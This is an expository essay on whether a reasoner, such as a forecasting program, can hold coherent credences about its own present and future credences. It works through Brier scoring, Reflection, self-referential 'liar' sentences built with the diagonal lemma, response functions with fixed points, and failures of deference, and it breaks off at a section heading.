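# Can an AI Hold Coherent Probabilistic Beliefs About Its Own Future Beliefs?

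## Credence, coherence and calibration

A reasoner that believes things to a greater or lesser degree can have such beliefs about almost anything, including its own beliefs. A weather program that puts the probability of rain on Saturday at 40% can also put a probability on the claim that by Friday it will have raised that figure above 50%. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have studied what happens when a reasoner applies the ordinary rules of probability to itself. Most claims cause no problems, but claims whose truth depends on the probability the reasoner gives them do. Suppose someone asks a forecasting program about the sentence "At noon tomorrow this program will give this sentence a probability below 1/2". The sentence is true if the program gives it a low probability at noon and false if it gives it a high one, so any forecast the program makes seems bound to be bad.

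Responses to such sentences differ mainly in which ordinary principle they give up, so the principles need to be explained first. All of them work well, and good arguments support them, as long as the claims do not refer to the reasoner's own probabilities.

### Degrees of belief

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A reasoner is coherent if its credences obey the axioms of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) states them in this form, where C(X) is the credence in X:

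- C(X) = 1 if X is a logical truth, and C(X) = 0 if X is a contradiction.
- C(X or Y) = C(X) + C(Y) whenever X and Y cannot both be true.

Credences in a claim and its negation must sum to 1, because "X or not-X" is a logical truth and its two halves exclude each other. Logically equivalent claims must also get equal credence. If X and Y are equivalent, then exactly one of Y and not-X is true, so C(Y) + C(not-X) = 1. Since C(X) + C(not-X) = 1 as well, C(Y) = C(X). This rule becomes important when a sentence is equivalent to a statement about the reasoner's own credence in that sentence.

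Coherence is a demanding ideal. A coherent reasoner is certain of every logical truth, however long the proof, and no actual program manages that.

Mathematicians usually attach probabilities to events, meaning sets of possible outcomes. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, attaches them to sentences instead. This lets us write down a sentence about a probability and ask how probable it is before working out which possible situations would make it true, which is the hard step when the sentence refers to itself.

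One traditional case for coherence appeals to betting. *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) gives the example of someone who has credence 0.75 that a coin will land heads and 0.75 that it will land tails, and who treats 75 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 on either outcome. A bookmaker sells this person one ticket on heads and one on tails for a total of $1.50, then pays out $1 on exactly one, for a certain profit of 50 cents. The other main case appeals to accuracy and requires a way to score credences.

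### Two ways to score a forecaster

Calibration is a match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a program gives rain a probability of 0.7 on each of ten days and it rains on seven of them, the program is perfectly calibrated over those days.

The Brier score measures something else, the distance between credences and the truth. Count truth as 1 and falsehood as 0, square the gap between each credence and the truth, and take the average; lower is better. A credence of 0.7 in rain costs (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 on a wet day and 0.7² = 0.49 on a dry one, so the program's score over the ten days is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49)/10 = 0.21. Now take a rival that gave 0.9 on each of the seven wet days and 0.2 on each of the three dry ones. Its score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.04)/10 = 0.019. The rival is not calibrated, since it rained on every day to which it gave 0.9, and it is still by far the better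 guide to the weather. (Some authors add up the squares instead of averaging them, or reverse the sign so that higher is better. For a fixed set of claims neither choice changes which credences come out ahead.)

An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism*, gives a more extreme case. Of 1,000 coin tosses, only the first lands heads. A credence of 0.001 in "heads on toss 1" is then perfectly calibrated, because one in a thousand claims of that kind is true. But this particular claim is true, so 0.001 is about as far from the truth as a credence can get. The example also shows that calibration depends on how claims are grouped. Someone has to decide which claims count as the same kind, and for a one-off question like the noon sentence there may be no obvious grouping.

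The Brier score rewards honesty, in the following sense. Someone with credence p in a claim who states the number x instead expects a penalty of

$$p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2,$$

which is lowest at x = p. With p = 0.7, stating 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21, against 0.25 for stating 0.5 and 0.30 for stating 1. Scores with this property are called strictly proper. The calculation holds p fixed while x varies, which is fine for rain. It is not fine for a claim whose probability moves with the number stated.

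### The accuracy argument for coherence

Suppose a reasoner has credence 0.6 in a claim X and also 0.6 in its negation. Compare credences of 0.5 and 0.5:

| Credences in X and not-X | Brier score if X is true | Brier score if X is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | (0.16 + 0.36)/2 = 0.26 | (0.36 + 0.16)/2 = 0.26 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | (0.25 + 0.25)/2 = 0.25 | (0.25 + 0.25)/2 = 0.25 |

The coherent pair is more accurate whether X is true or false. The reasoner can therefore tell, without knowing anything about X, that its credences are less accurate than they could be.

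Any incoherent pair of credences in X and not-X, symmetrical or not, has a worse Brier score than some coherent pair, whether X is true or false. Each pair is a point in a square, with the credence in X along one side and the credence in not-X up the other. The corner (1, 0) represents X being true, and (0, 1) represents X being false. The coherent pairs lie on the straight line between these corners, and the squared distance from a point to a corner is twice the Brier score in that case. Moving an incoherent point to the nearest point on the line brings it closer to both corners. For example, credences of 0.7 and 0.6 sum to 1.3, and subtracting 0.15 from each gives 0.55 and 0.45. The score then falls from 0.225 to 0.2025 if X is true, and from 0.325 to 0.3025 if X is false.

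In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce based an argument on this kind of result, drawing on a mathematical tradition that goes back to Bruno de Finetti. The theorem behind the current version of the argument applies to any finite set of claims closed under "and", "or" and "not", and to any continuous, strictly proper score. Under these conditions, every incoherent set of credences is dominated, meaning that some coherent set is more accurate in every possible world, and no coherent set is dominated. The second part is essential because if coherent credences were dominated too, being dominated would not count against incoherence. The conclusion that rationality requires coherence also depends on the premise that it is irrational to hold credences that are dominated by an undominated alternative.

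The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson with the objection that accuracy may not be all that matters. Suppose the evidence fixes the chance of heads at 0.7, and a reasoner has credence 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Every pair of credences that is more accurate however the coin lands moves the credence in heads away from 0.7, and so fits the evidence about heads less well. The objection seems weak as a defense of the 0.6, though, since evidence that supports 0.7 for heads supports 0.3 for tails equally well.

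A more important limitation for self-reference is that the table compares two pairs of credences while holding the truth of X fixed. If adopting 0.5 instead of 0.6 could change whether X is true, comparing the pairs column by column would no longer settle which one to adopt.

### Credences about credences

The axioms allow X to be a claim about credences. Campbell-Moore borrows an example from the logician Haim Gaifman, who found it in the *New Yorker*. A forecaster announces a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 70% chance that later this evening the chance of rain will be 80%. The 70% figure is a probability for a future probability.

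The simplest principle about such credences is introspection, which holds when a reasoner is certain what its present credences are. In symbols, if C(q) = t, then C("C(q) = t") = 1. A program that keeps its credences in a table can seemingly satisfy this easily by looking up the entry, although self-reference can bring introspection into conflict with coherence. For people, and for programs without reliable access to their own workings, introspection is a substantial idealization.

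### Reflection

How should a reasoner's credences today relate to the ones it expects to have later? The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed an answer in 1984 under the name Reflection. On the supposition that one's later credence in a claim will be r, one's present credence in it should be r:

$$C_0(A \mid C_1(A) = r) = r.$$

Here C₀ is the present credence function, C₁ is the later one, and the bar means "on the supposition that". Credence in A on the supposition that B is C(A and B) divided by C(B). A reasoner updates by conditioning if, when it learns B and nothing more, it sets its new credence in any claim A to its previous credence in A on the supposition that B.

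In the ordinary case Reflection is a consequence of conditioning. Suppose a program will read a barometer tonight and find the pressure either falling or steady. Its credences today are these:

| | Rain tomorrow | No rain tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure falling | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Pressure steady | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

If the pressure is falling, the program will condition on that and move to 0.30/0.50 = 0.6 for rain. If the pressure is steady, it will move to 0.10/0.50 = 0.2. The program knows all this in advance, so for it the supposition "tonight my credence in rain will be 0.6" amounts to the supposition that the pressure is falling, and on that supposition its credence in rain is already 0.6. The same goes for 0.2. Both cases are instances of Reflection. Weighting the two later credences by their probabilities gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5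 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is today's credence. (The 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4 are Zollman and Dorst's numbers; the barometer is added.)

The same reasoning applies when there are more possible pieces of evidence. If several of them would lead to the same later credence r, then today's credence given each is r, so today's credence given that one of them turns up is also r.

Some authors use the name Reflection only for the weaker, averaged version, on which today's credence equals the expected later one. Suppose the program expects to end up at 0.6 or 0.2 with equal probability, but thinks both later credences will be too moderate, so it considers rain 80% likely if it ends up at 0.6 and impossible if it ends up at 0.2. Today's credence is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4, which equals the average of the later credences, but van Fraassen's principle fails at both values.

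Reflection can also be used to check the *New Yorker* forecaster's numbers. Today's 60% should equal the probability-weighted average of this evening's possible figures. If there is a 70% chance that the evening figure will be 80%, it must average about 13% in the remaining 30% of cases, because 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.133 ≈ 0.6. If the forecaster expected 50% in those cases instead, today's figure should already be 71%.

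There is also an accuracy argument, based on a theorem of Richard Pettigrew's that the Stanford Encyclopedia reports. If a reasoner's present credences are not a weighted average of its possible later ones, some other combination of present and later credences is sure to be more accurate in total. Suppose a program's credence in a claim is 0.4 today and will be either 0.5 or 0.6 tomorrow. It would be more accurate if it started at 0.45, then stayed there in the first case and moved to 0.55 in the second. In the first case, its total squared error would drop from 0.61 to 0.605 if the claim is true and from 0.41 to 0.405 if it is false. In the second, the total would drop from 0.52 to 0.505 either way. Roughly, a program that is sure it will raise its credence should have raised it already. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, proves that a shift from present credences to a set of possible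 later ones can be represented as conditioning exactly when a general form of Reflection connects them.

Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, sets out the conditions for the derivation. The reasoner must satisfy introspection, and its possible pieces of evidence must exclude one another and cover every case. It must also be certain that it will update by conditioning and that whatever it comes to treat as evidence will be true. Where these conditions fail, following Reflection can lead to badly mistaken credences. In one of Briggs's examples, originally from David Christensen, you know that you are about to take a drug that will make you 99% confident you can fly by flapping your arms, but this gives you no reason to be 99% confident now. In another, due to William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget it, remembering only that you have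 spaghetti one night in ten. You should not now lower your credence that you are eating spaghetti to 10%. A program about to lose its records would be in much the same position. Spohn (2023) concludes that a later self deserves deference as an expert when it will be better informed, which is not always the case.

The introspection condition is easy to overlook. Zollman and Dorst describe a reasoner who will become certain of heads if a fair coin lands heads, and will keep a credence of 0.5 if it lands tails. If the reasoner knew both its own credence and how it responds to the coin, it could infer tails from the 0.5. So to stay at 0.5 while knowing how it responds, it has to be unsure what its credence is. Its expected later credence in heads is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, although its credence today is 0.5.

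### Beliefs about later beliefs in a working program

A program that plans needs credences about its later credences to decide what information to gather. In the barometer example, the program's expected Brier score for rain is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 without the reading. With the reading, it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 after one result and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 after the other, an average of 0.20. The reading therefore improves the expected score by 0.04. The program can weigh that improvement against the resources needed to take the reading, but only if it can predict what it would believe after each result. Forecasting programs may also have to predict their own later figures to predict events such as elections or bank runs, because people act on published forecasts.

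The probability a program "gives" to a claim can mean an internal probability or a stated one. An internal probability is a number the program computes as it works. A language model, which writes text a fragment at a time, computes a probability for each possible next fragment and typically picks one at random according to those probabilities. A stated probability is a figure the program reports, like the "70%" in "I am 70% sure". The output is the whole text, which may contain an answer but no probability.

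The confidence a model states can differ from the probabilities it computes internally. Suppose a user asks a model whether it will rain, and the model's internal probabilities for the first word of its reply are 0.8 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No". It will answer "No" in about one run out of five. If the user then asks how sure it is, the model may write "95%", and nothing in the mechanism forces that figure to match the 0.8. The 0.8 is the probability that the next word is "Yes", which also depends on how people tend to phrase their answers, so it isn't automatically a credence in rain.

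In the running example, we define the forecasting program's credence as the number it publishes at noon, so this number determines whether the noon sentence is true. For a language model, we would first have to specify which number counts as its credence.

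## How a sentence about its own probability produces a contradiction

At noon the forecasting program must publish a probability x for the noon sentence, "At noon tomorrow this program will give this sentence a probability below 1/2". If x is below 1/2, the sentence is true and the Brier penalty is (1 − x)², which is more than 0.25. Otherwise the sentence is false and the penalty is x², which is at least 0.25. The program therefore minimizes its penalty by publishing 0.5, the same probability it might have given with no information about the question.

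After noon, anyone can find out whether the sentence is true by checking whether the published figure is below 1/2. Another forecaster with a copy of the program and its data could run the copy in advance and correctly give the noon sentence a credence of 0 or 1, but the program itself cannot correctly give it either value.

People could face the same problem. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a friend with a brain scanner precise enough to read your degrees of belief. The friend asks how probable you find the claim that at exactly 10 a.m. tomorrow you will give this very claim a probability below 80%.

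The problem remains even in a language without the phrase "this sentence". The language of arithmetic has no such phrase, but once it can express claims about probability, it contains a sentence of the same kind.

### Building the sentence from arithmetic

Every sentence is a finite string of symbols, so a fixed scheme can assign each one a unique whole number, much as a text file on a computer is one long binary number. Operations on sentences, such as putting "not" in front or filling in a blank, then correspond to operations on numbers, which arithmetic can describe. Adding vocabulary for credences lets the language express "the credence in sentence number n is at least 1/2", still without any sentence referring to itself.

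The construction has three steps:

1. Write sub(m, n) for the number of the sentence that results from taking formula number m, which contains a blank, and filling the blank with the number n.
2. Consider the formula "The credence in sentence number sub(v, v) is not at least 1/2", where v is the blank. Like every formula it has a number. Call that number k.
3. Fill the blank with k. The result is "The credence in sentence number sub(k, k) is not at least 1/2". Call this sentence π.

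Which sentence has the number sub(k, k)? By the definition of sub, it is the sentence that results from filling the blank in formula k with k, and that sentence is π. So π is true exactly when the credence in π is not at least 1/2:

$$\pi \leftrightarrow \text{not } (C(\pi) \geq 1/2).$$

This equivalence is a theorem of arithmetic because it depends only on the value of sub(k, k), which anyone can calculate. The general result, called the diagonal lemma, is that for any formula with one blank, there is a sentence provably equivalent to the claim that the formula holds of that sentence's own number. Kurt Gödel used an instance of it in 1931 to prove the incompleteness theorems. Leaving out the "not" in step 2 gives a self-supporting counterpart of π, a sentence provably equivalent to "the credence in this sentence is at least 1/2".

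The method also works for programs. Garrabrant and colleagues replace the symbol for credence with the source code of the program that computes the probabilities, and they add a date. Their sentence for day n is provably equivalent to the claim that this code, on day n, gives the sentence a probability below 1/2. The noon sentence has this form if the program's code and inputs together determine the probability it publishes.

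### Why no credence fits

Campbell-Moore proves that a coherent and introspective reasoner cannot have any credence in π. Coherence here includes certainty about the theorems of arithmetic, so the reasoner must give equal credence to provably equivalent sentences. The proof needs introspection only about whether the reasoner's credence in π is at least 1/2. If it is, the reasoner is certain that it is, and if it isn't, the reasoner is certain that it isn't.

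Suppose C(π) is at least 1/2.

- By introspection, C("C(π) is at least 1/2") = 1.
- By coherence, the negation of that claim has credence 0.
- The negation is provably equivalent to π, so C(π) = 0, which is not at least 1/2.

Suppose instead that C(π) is below 1/2.

- By introspection, C("C(π) is not at least 1/2") = 1.
- That claim is provably equivalent to π, so C(π) = 1, which is not below 1/2.

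A credence of exactly 1/2 falls under the first case, so it doesn't avoid the contradiction. Changing the threshold doesn't avoid it either, because the same steps work for any threshold greater than 0 and at most 1.

The proof doesn't depend on whether π is true. In the ordinary liar paradox, about the sentence "This sentence is not true", the contradiction comes from basic assumptions about truth itself. If a reasoner has credence 0.3 in π, then π is true, which is not a contradiction. But the reasoner must be either incoherent or not certain which side of 1/2 its own credence is on.

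Even a weaker form of introspection produces a contradiction if everything provable has probability 1. In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022) study a system where this holds, including for provable statements about probability. They then add the axiom that if a sentence has probability 1, the claim that it has probability 1 also has probability 1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence λ equivalent to "the probability of λ is not 1". Suppose λ has probability 1. By the new axiom, "λ has probability 1" also has probability 1. But this claim is equivalent to the negation of λ, so the negation has probability 1 and λ has probability 0, contrary to the supposition. This proves that λ does not have probability 1, which is equivalent to λ itself. So λ is a theorem and must have probability 1, which contradicts what was just proved.

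The corresponding axiom for lack of certainty also leads to a contradiction. It states that if a sentence has probability below 1, then the claim that its probability is below 1 has probability 1. If λ had probability below 1, the claim that it does would have probability 1, and so would λ, which is equivalent to that claim. This contradicts the assumption, so λ must have probability 1. But then λ is false, so its negation is a theorem and also has probability 1.

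These two arguments are limited because they treat introspection as an axiom, which makes the reasoner certain that it is introspective. Cieśliński and colleagues point out that their proof does not rule out a reasoner that is in fact certain of all its certainties without this being an axiom. Campbell-Moore's theorem assumes more introspection, on both sides of the threshold, but it applies even if the reasoner does not know that it is introspective.

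### The promotion and the handstand

Campbell-Moore gives an everyday counterpart to π, adapted from an example by Hilary Greaves. Alice wants a promotion, but her insecure boss promotes only people who seem to lack confidence. Alice cannot fake a lack of confidence, so she will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 1/2. If she doesn't know the boss's rule, she can consistently be 80% confident and turn out to be wrong. If she is certain of the rule, "Alice will get the promotion" can replace π in the proof, and any credence she has in it leads to a contradiction.

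The handstand example has the opposite structure. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that only self-doubt could stop you from doing a handstand, and that you will succeed if and only if your credence in success is at least 1/2. Whether you are certain that you will succeed or certain that you will fail, you are coherent, introspective and right. This is Campbell-Moore's version of an example from Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, where Carr connects it with William James's remarks on faith that makes itself true.

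Alice can avoid the contradiction by doubting the boss's rule, since she learned it from experience, but this way out is not available for π. The philosophers Andy Egan and Adam Elga argue that a rational person would never come to believe such a rule about herself. Alice's doubt has to be considerable, though. Suppose she is coherent and introspective and has credence 0.3 in the promotion. She is certain that her credence is below 1/2, so for her the rule holds exactly if she gets the promotion, and her credence in the rule must also be 0.3. If her credence in the promotion is 0.8, she is certain that it is not below 1/2, so for her the rule holds exactly if she doesn't get the promotion, and her credence in the rule must be 0.2. Her credence in the rule can be at most 0.5, when her credence in the promotion is also 0.5. That seems far too low if she has watched the boss apply the rule to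 fifty colleagues without exception.

A coherent reasoner, in the sense of the theorem, cannot doubt the corresponding equivalence for π, because that would mean doubting a calculation with whole numbers. The noon sentence is an intermediate case. The code's output is a mathematical matter, and a program with access to its own source code can prove that the equivalence holds for that output. But the program has only empirical grounds for believing that the machine will run this code at noon and that the computed figure will be the one that appears. It could doubt these claims, but by the same arithmetic as in Alice's case, it would need a credence of at least 0.5 that something will go wrong. That is hard to justify for a program that has published correctly every day for a year.

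### The response function

*Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* (Bowen, 2021) traces the probabilistic liar to situations where a reasoner's credence in a claim can be evidence that the claim is true. All the examples above share this feature, and a simple graph shows why some of them are harmless.

A claim's response function f gives, for each credence x that a reasoner might have in the claim, the claim's truth value (1 for true, 0 for false) or, if the outcome is partly random, its chance. For the claim that it will rain, f is constant, because the weather doesn't depend on the reasoner's credence. Suppose the reasoner is introspective, coherent and certain of f. If its credence in the claim is x, it is certain that its credence is x, so it is also certain that the claim's truth value or chance is f(x). Its credence in the claim must then be f(x). For chances, this step uses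 David Lewis's Principal Principle, under which a reasoner should match its credence to a chance it knows. So x = f(x), which means that x is a fixed point of f.

In a square with x along the bottom and f(x) up the side, the fixed points of f are where its graph meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right.

- For the noon sentence, π and Alice's promotion, the graph runs along the top of the square until just before 1/2, then drops to the bottom and stays there. At the drop it jumps from above the diagonal to below it without touching it. There is no fixed point.
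- For the handstand, the graph runs along the bottom until just before 1/2 and then along the top. It meets the diagonal at 0 and at 1. A credence of 0.7 is not a fixed point, because someone who is certain of having it, and certain of the rule, should be certain of success.
- In Carr's original handstand example there is no threshold. The chance of success equals your credence, whatever it is, so the graph is the diagonal itself and every credence is a fixed point.

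When there are several fixed points, coherence and introspection don't determine which one your credence should be. In Carr's example, your credence in success was 0.5 supposing the teacher's information is correct, so it is 0.5 after you condition on that information. Someone whose conditional credence was 0.9 would end up at 0.9 and be equally right about the chance.

A continuous response function, meaning one without jumps, always has a fixed point, where f(x) = x. At x = 0, the difference f(x) − x equals f(0), which cannot be negative. At x = 1, it equals f(1) − 1, which cannot be positive. Because the difference is continuous, it must equal zero for some x between 0 and 1 inclusive.

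Carr mentions a storyline from the television comedy *Arrested Development* in which an actor auditions for the part of a frightened prison inmate. Believing that he won't get the part frightens him, which improves his chances. Suppose his chance is 0.7 if he has no hope and falls steadily to 0.2 if he is certain of success. Then f(x) = 0.7 − 0.5x, and the only fixed point is 0.7/1.5, or about 0.47. An actor with that credence has no reason to change it, even if he knows exactly how his confidence affects the audition. So a belief can undermine itself without producing a contradiction. In Alice's case, the contradiction comes from the sudden drop.

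Suppose Alice's boss is slightly less exact, and the chance of promotion falls in a straight line from 1 at credence 0.50 to 0 at credence 0.51. There is now a fixed point at about 0.505, but it is not much use to Alice unless she can control her credence very finely. An error of about half a percentage point makes the promotion certain if her credence is too low and impossible if it is too high.

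The credence in π determines whether π is true or false, so π's response function can only take the values 1 and 0. Such a function is continuous only if it is constant, which would mean that the credence made no difference to whether π is true. A continuous response requires something intermediate, such as a chance.

### Why not forbid such sentences?

The usual way to forbid sentences about their own probability is to split the language into levels, following Alfred Tarski's response to the liar paradox. The lowest level contains no talk of probability. The next level contains "probability₁", which applies only to sentences of the lowest level. The one after that contains "probability₂", which applies to sentences of both levels below it, and so on. Logicians call this kind of probability typed. A sentence about its own probability would have to be on a lower level than itself, so π cannot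 be written. Cieśliński and colleagues note that philosophers normally treat probability as typed, often without saying so.

Campbell-Moore argues that a typed language gives up too much expressive power. "All tautologies have probability 1" is one of the axioms of probability, and a reasoner ought to be able to believe it about its own credences. In a typed language it can only believe separate versions, one for tautologies that don't mention probability, another for those that mention probability₁, and so on. It could instead accept an infinite list with a separate entry for each tautology, but a list is not a single claim that it can believe, doubt or use in a proof. No list of particular cases can replace "Chris has some credence strictly between 0 and 1", because the claim doesn't specify which credence. A forecasting program would also be unable to state that 70% of all the claims it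 rates at 70% are true, which is the kind of claim it needs to check its calibration.

An untyped language can express "Everything this system proves has probability 1", but Cieśliński and colleagues show that no consistent system extending theirs can prove this about itself. Suppose one could. Take a sentence φ equivalent to "the system proves φ, but φ does not have probability 1". This contradicts the general claim, so the system refutes φ and therefore also proves that φ has probability 0. By the general claim again, the system proves that it does not prove φ. Since an inconsistent system proves everything, the system has now proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says no consistent system of this kind can do. The restricted claim that all theorems of the underlying mathematics have probability 1 does not cause this problem.

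Some researchers treat "it is at least 50% probable that" as an operator, a phrase that attaches to a sentence as "not" does, instead of as a property of numbered sentences. This allows probabilities of probabilities to any depth and rules out π, but it too gives up general statements about all sentences. It also doesn't resolve Alice's case, because the contradiction returns when we describe her situation by adding the premise "Alice will get the promotion if and only if it is not at least 50% probable, by her lights, that she will".

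Knowing in advance which sentences to forbid is also hard, as Saul Kripke argued in 1975 for ordinary claims about truth. Campbell-Moore describes a candidate, Smith, who says on a busy campaign day that he doesn't have high credence in anything the next Prime Minister says that day. Smith then wins the election, so his remark was about itself, although no one could have known this from its wording. The same could happen to the forecasting program if a user asks, "Will every figure this program publishes at noon be below 1/2?" If some other figure published at noon is 0.6, the answer is no and the question is harmless. If all the others are below 1/2, the answer depends entirely on the figure the program gives to this question, and the user has unintentionally asked about the noon sentence.

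## Which forms of trust in one's later credences fail

The contradiction in π concerns a reasoner's present credences. The noon sentence, N, is about tomorrow, so today the program can think about it much as an outsider would. Suppose the program is certain that its code will run as planned, and therefore that N is true exactly if its noon credence in N is below 1/2. It can then have coherent credences about N today and know what they are, but it cannot treat its noon credence in N as a guide to whether N is true.

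### Reflection and the noon sentence

Suppose the program expects to publish either 0.4 or 0.6 at noon, depending on data it has not yet received, and considers them equally likely.

| Noon credence in N | Today's credence that this will be the figure | Today's credence in N, supposing this figure | Credence Reflection requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |

Today's credence in N is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which violates no axiom of probability. But Reflection fails in both rows, and it would fail with any other figures. On the supposition that the noon credence will be r, the program's credence in N is 1 if r is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. That credence could equal r, as Reflection requires, only if r were 0 or 1, but it is 1 when r = 0 and 0 when r = 1.

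If a reasoner knows the response function f for its later credence in a claim, then on the supposition that this credence will be r, its credence today should be f(r). So Reflection holds at r only if r is a fixed point of f. For example, if the actor whose chance is 0.7 − 0.5x supposes that he will walk into the audition with a credence of 0.2, he should now put his chances at 0.6. The noon sentence has no fixed point, so Reflection fails for every value of r.

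A continuous response does not always make later credences trustworthy either. Reaber's *Rational Feedback* describes a mind reader who measures your credence in a claim today and again tomorrow, then sets the claim's chance to the difference between the two. Suppose today's credence is 0.6. If you remember this tomorrow, you will move to 0.3, the only credence that matches the resulting chance. Today's credence is then twice the chance, and you could have worked this out in advance. Any credence above 0 today has the same problem. If today's credence is 0, the chance will equal tomorrow's credence. You could move to 0.3 tomorrow and be right, which would make today's 0 wrong. So 0 is correct today only if you can count on staying there, and tomorrow you will have no particular reason to stay.

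### When the average matches

The averaged form of Reflection holds in the example, because the expected noon credence is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, the same as today's credence.

This match is no reason to rely on the noon figure. Suppose the program must bet a dollar at even odds at noon, for or against N, and will choose the side that its noon credence favors. If the figure is 0.4, it will bet against a true sentence, and if it is 0.6, it will bet on a false one. The program can see today that it will lose the dollar, whereas it would expect to break even if it picked a side now. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with the same structure, using credences of 0.2 and 0.8, and calls the source of these credences an "anti-expert". Garrabrant and colleagues describe the extreme case of a later self who will be completely certain and always wrong.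 The averaged form holds even in that case if today's credence is 0.5.

The match also requires today's credence to be split evenly between the two possible noon figures. Let p be today's credence that the noon figure will be 0.4 rather than 0.6. Then today's credence in N is p, while the expected noon credence in N is 0.4p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 − 0.2p. These are equal only when p = 0.5. At p = 0.8, for example, the expected noon credence is 0.44.

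The averaged form fails whenever the program is certain whether its noon credence in N will be below 1/2, even if it is uncertain of the exact figure. If it is certain that the noon credence will be below 1/2, today's credence in N is 1, but the expected noon credence is below 1/2. If it is certain that the noon credence will be at least 1/2, today's credence in N is 0, but the expected noon credence is at least 1/2.

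A program that minimizes its Brier penalty will publish 0.5 at noon, and it may well know this about itself. If so, it should be certain today that N is false. It can correctly give N a credence of 0 this evening, publish 0.5 at noon and return to 0 a minute later. To satisfy the averaged form, it would have to remain unsure what its own code will do, which is a strange requirement for a principle of rationality.

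### Deferring to any source at all

Campbell-Moore proves that the difficulty is not special to later credences. Let A be a coherent reasoner and let B be any source of probabilities, such as another forecaster. Suppose A defers to B in the following modest sense, for every claim:

- Supposing that B's credence in the claim is at least 1/2, A's credence in it is at least 1/2.
- Supposing that B's credence in the claim is not at least 1/2, A's credence in it is below 1/2.

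Reflection implies both conditions when B is A's later self and has finitely many possible credences in the claim. Given that B's credence is at least 1/2, A's credence is a weighted average of B's possible credences at or above 1/2, so it is also at least 1/2. The same reasoning works below 1/2.

Now use the diagonal lemma to construct a sentence π that is provably equivalent to "B's credence in π is not at least 1/2".

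Suppose A's credence in π is above 0. Then A's credence in π conditional on π is 1. But π is equivalent to the claim that B's credence in π is not at least 1/2, and conditional on that claim, A's credence in π should be below 1/2.

Suppose instead that A's credence in π is 0. Then its credence in not-π is 1, and its credence in π conditional on not-π is 0. But not-π is equivalent to B's credence in π being at least 1/2, so deferring to B would require A's conditional credence to be at least 1/2. A therefore fails to defer to B in either case.

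The proof doesn't require B to be coherent, well informed or aware of its own credences. If B is objective chance, the result applies to Lewis's Principal Principle. If A and B are the same reasoner at the same time, the result rules out a form of self-trust that Campbell-Moore describes as weaker than introspection. So a program can't avoid the contradiction in π by giving up certainty about its present credences and treating them only as a guide to the truth.

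The theorem allows deference about some claims and not others. Dorst and colleagues point out that we defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. Similarly, the program can trust its noon credence in rain while distrusting its noon credence in N. But as with Smith's campaign remark, it may not always be able to tell in advance which claims to exclude.

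### The threshold form

The threshold form of self-trust says that, for every claim and every t, my present credence in the claim is at least t, supposing that my later credence in it is at least t. Dorst and colleagues discuss this condition under the name Simple Trust, as a way to defer to experts who are unsure of their own opinions. Full Reflection is impossible with such experts. Suppose an expert is only 70% sure that it has the credences it does. Conditional on its having those credences, you should be 100% sure that it has them, so you cannot share all of its opinions.

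The threshold form avoids this problem. If such an expert learned that its own credence in rain was at least 0.7, this might be new information, but normally it could only count in favor of rain. The noon sentence N is different, because learning that the noon credence in N is at least 1/2 is the strongest possible evidence against N.

In the example with 0.4 and 0.6, the threshold form holds for N at thresholds up to 0.4, because the supposition rules nothing out and today's credence in N stays at 0.5. It fails at thresholds above 0.4 and up to 0.6, because the supposition leaves only 0.6 as the noon credence, and today's credence in N drops to 0. If the program is certain that its noon credence in N will be 0.4, today's credence in N is 1, so the threshold form never fails for N. It does fail for the negation of N, to which a coherent program gives 0 today and will give 0.6 at noon.

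Dorst and colleagues prefer a stronger principle called Value. You satisfy it if, for any decision, you would be at least as happy to choose using the expert's credences as using your own. They prove that Value is equivalent to the threshold form extended from credences in claims to estimates of any quantity. The certain loss of a dollar shows directly that the program violates Value.

A weaker principle, New Reflection, can still hold. It requires your credences, on the supposition that an expert has certain credences, to match those the expert would have after learning that it has them. If the program is coherent at noon and publishes 0.4, it must be unsure what its own credence is. On learning that the figure was 0.4, it would become certain of N, and today's program is certain of N on the same supposition. The two therefore agree, but only about what to believe after seeing the published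 figure and inferring N from it. Dorst and colleagues object that you can satisfy New Reflection while being sure that the expert's actual opinions are misleading.

Garrabrant and colleagues don't regard the failure of the threshold form as a defect. A reasoner that supposes an exact fact about its later credence has information that its later self lacked when settling on that credence, so it can improve on that credence. They compare the threshold form with the claim "Whatever I prove is true", which no consistent and sufficiently strong formal system can prove about itself in every case. Logical inductors do satisfy a version of the threshold form in which the supposition about the later credence is slightly blurred.

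### Deferring to the rational credence

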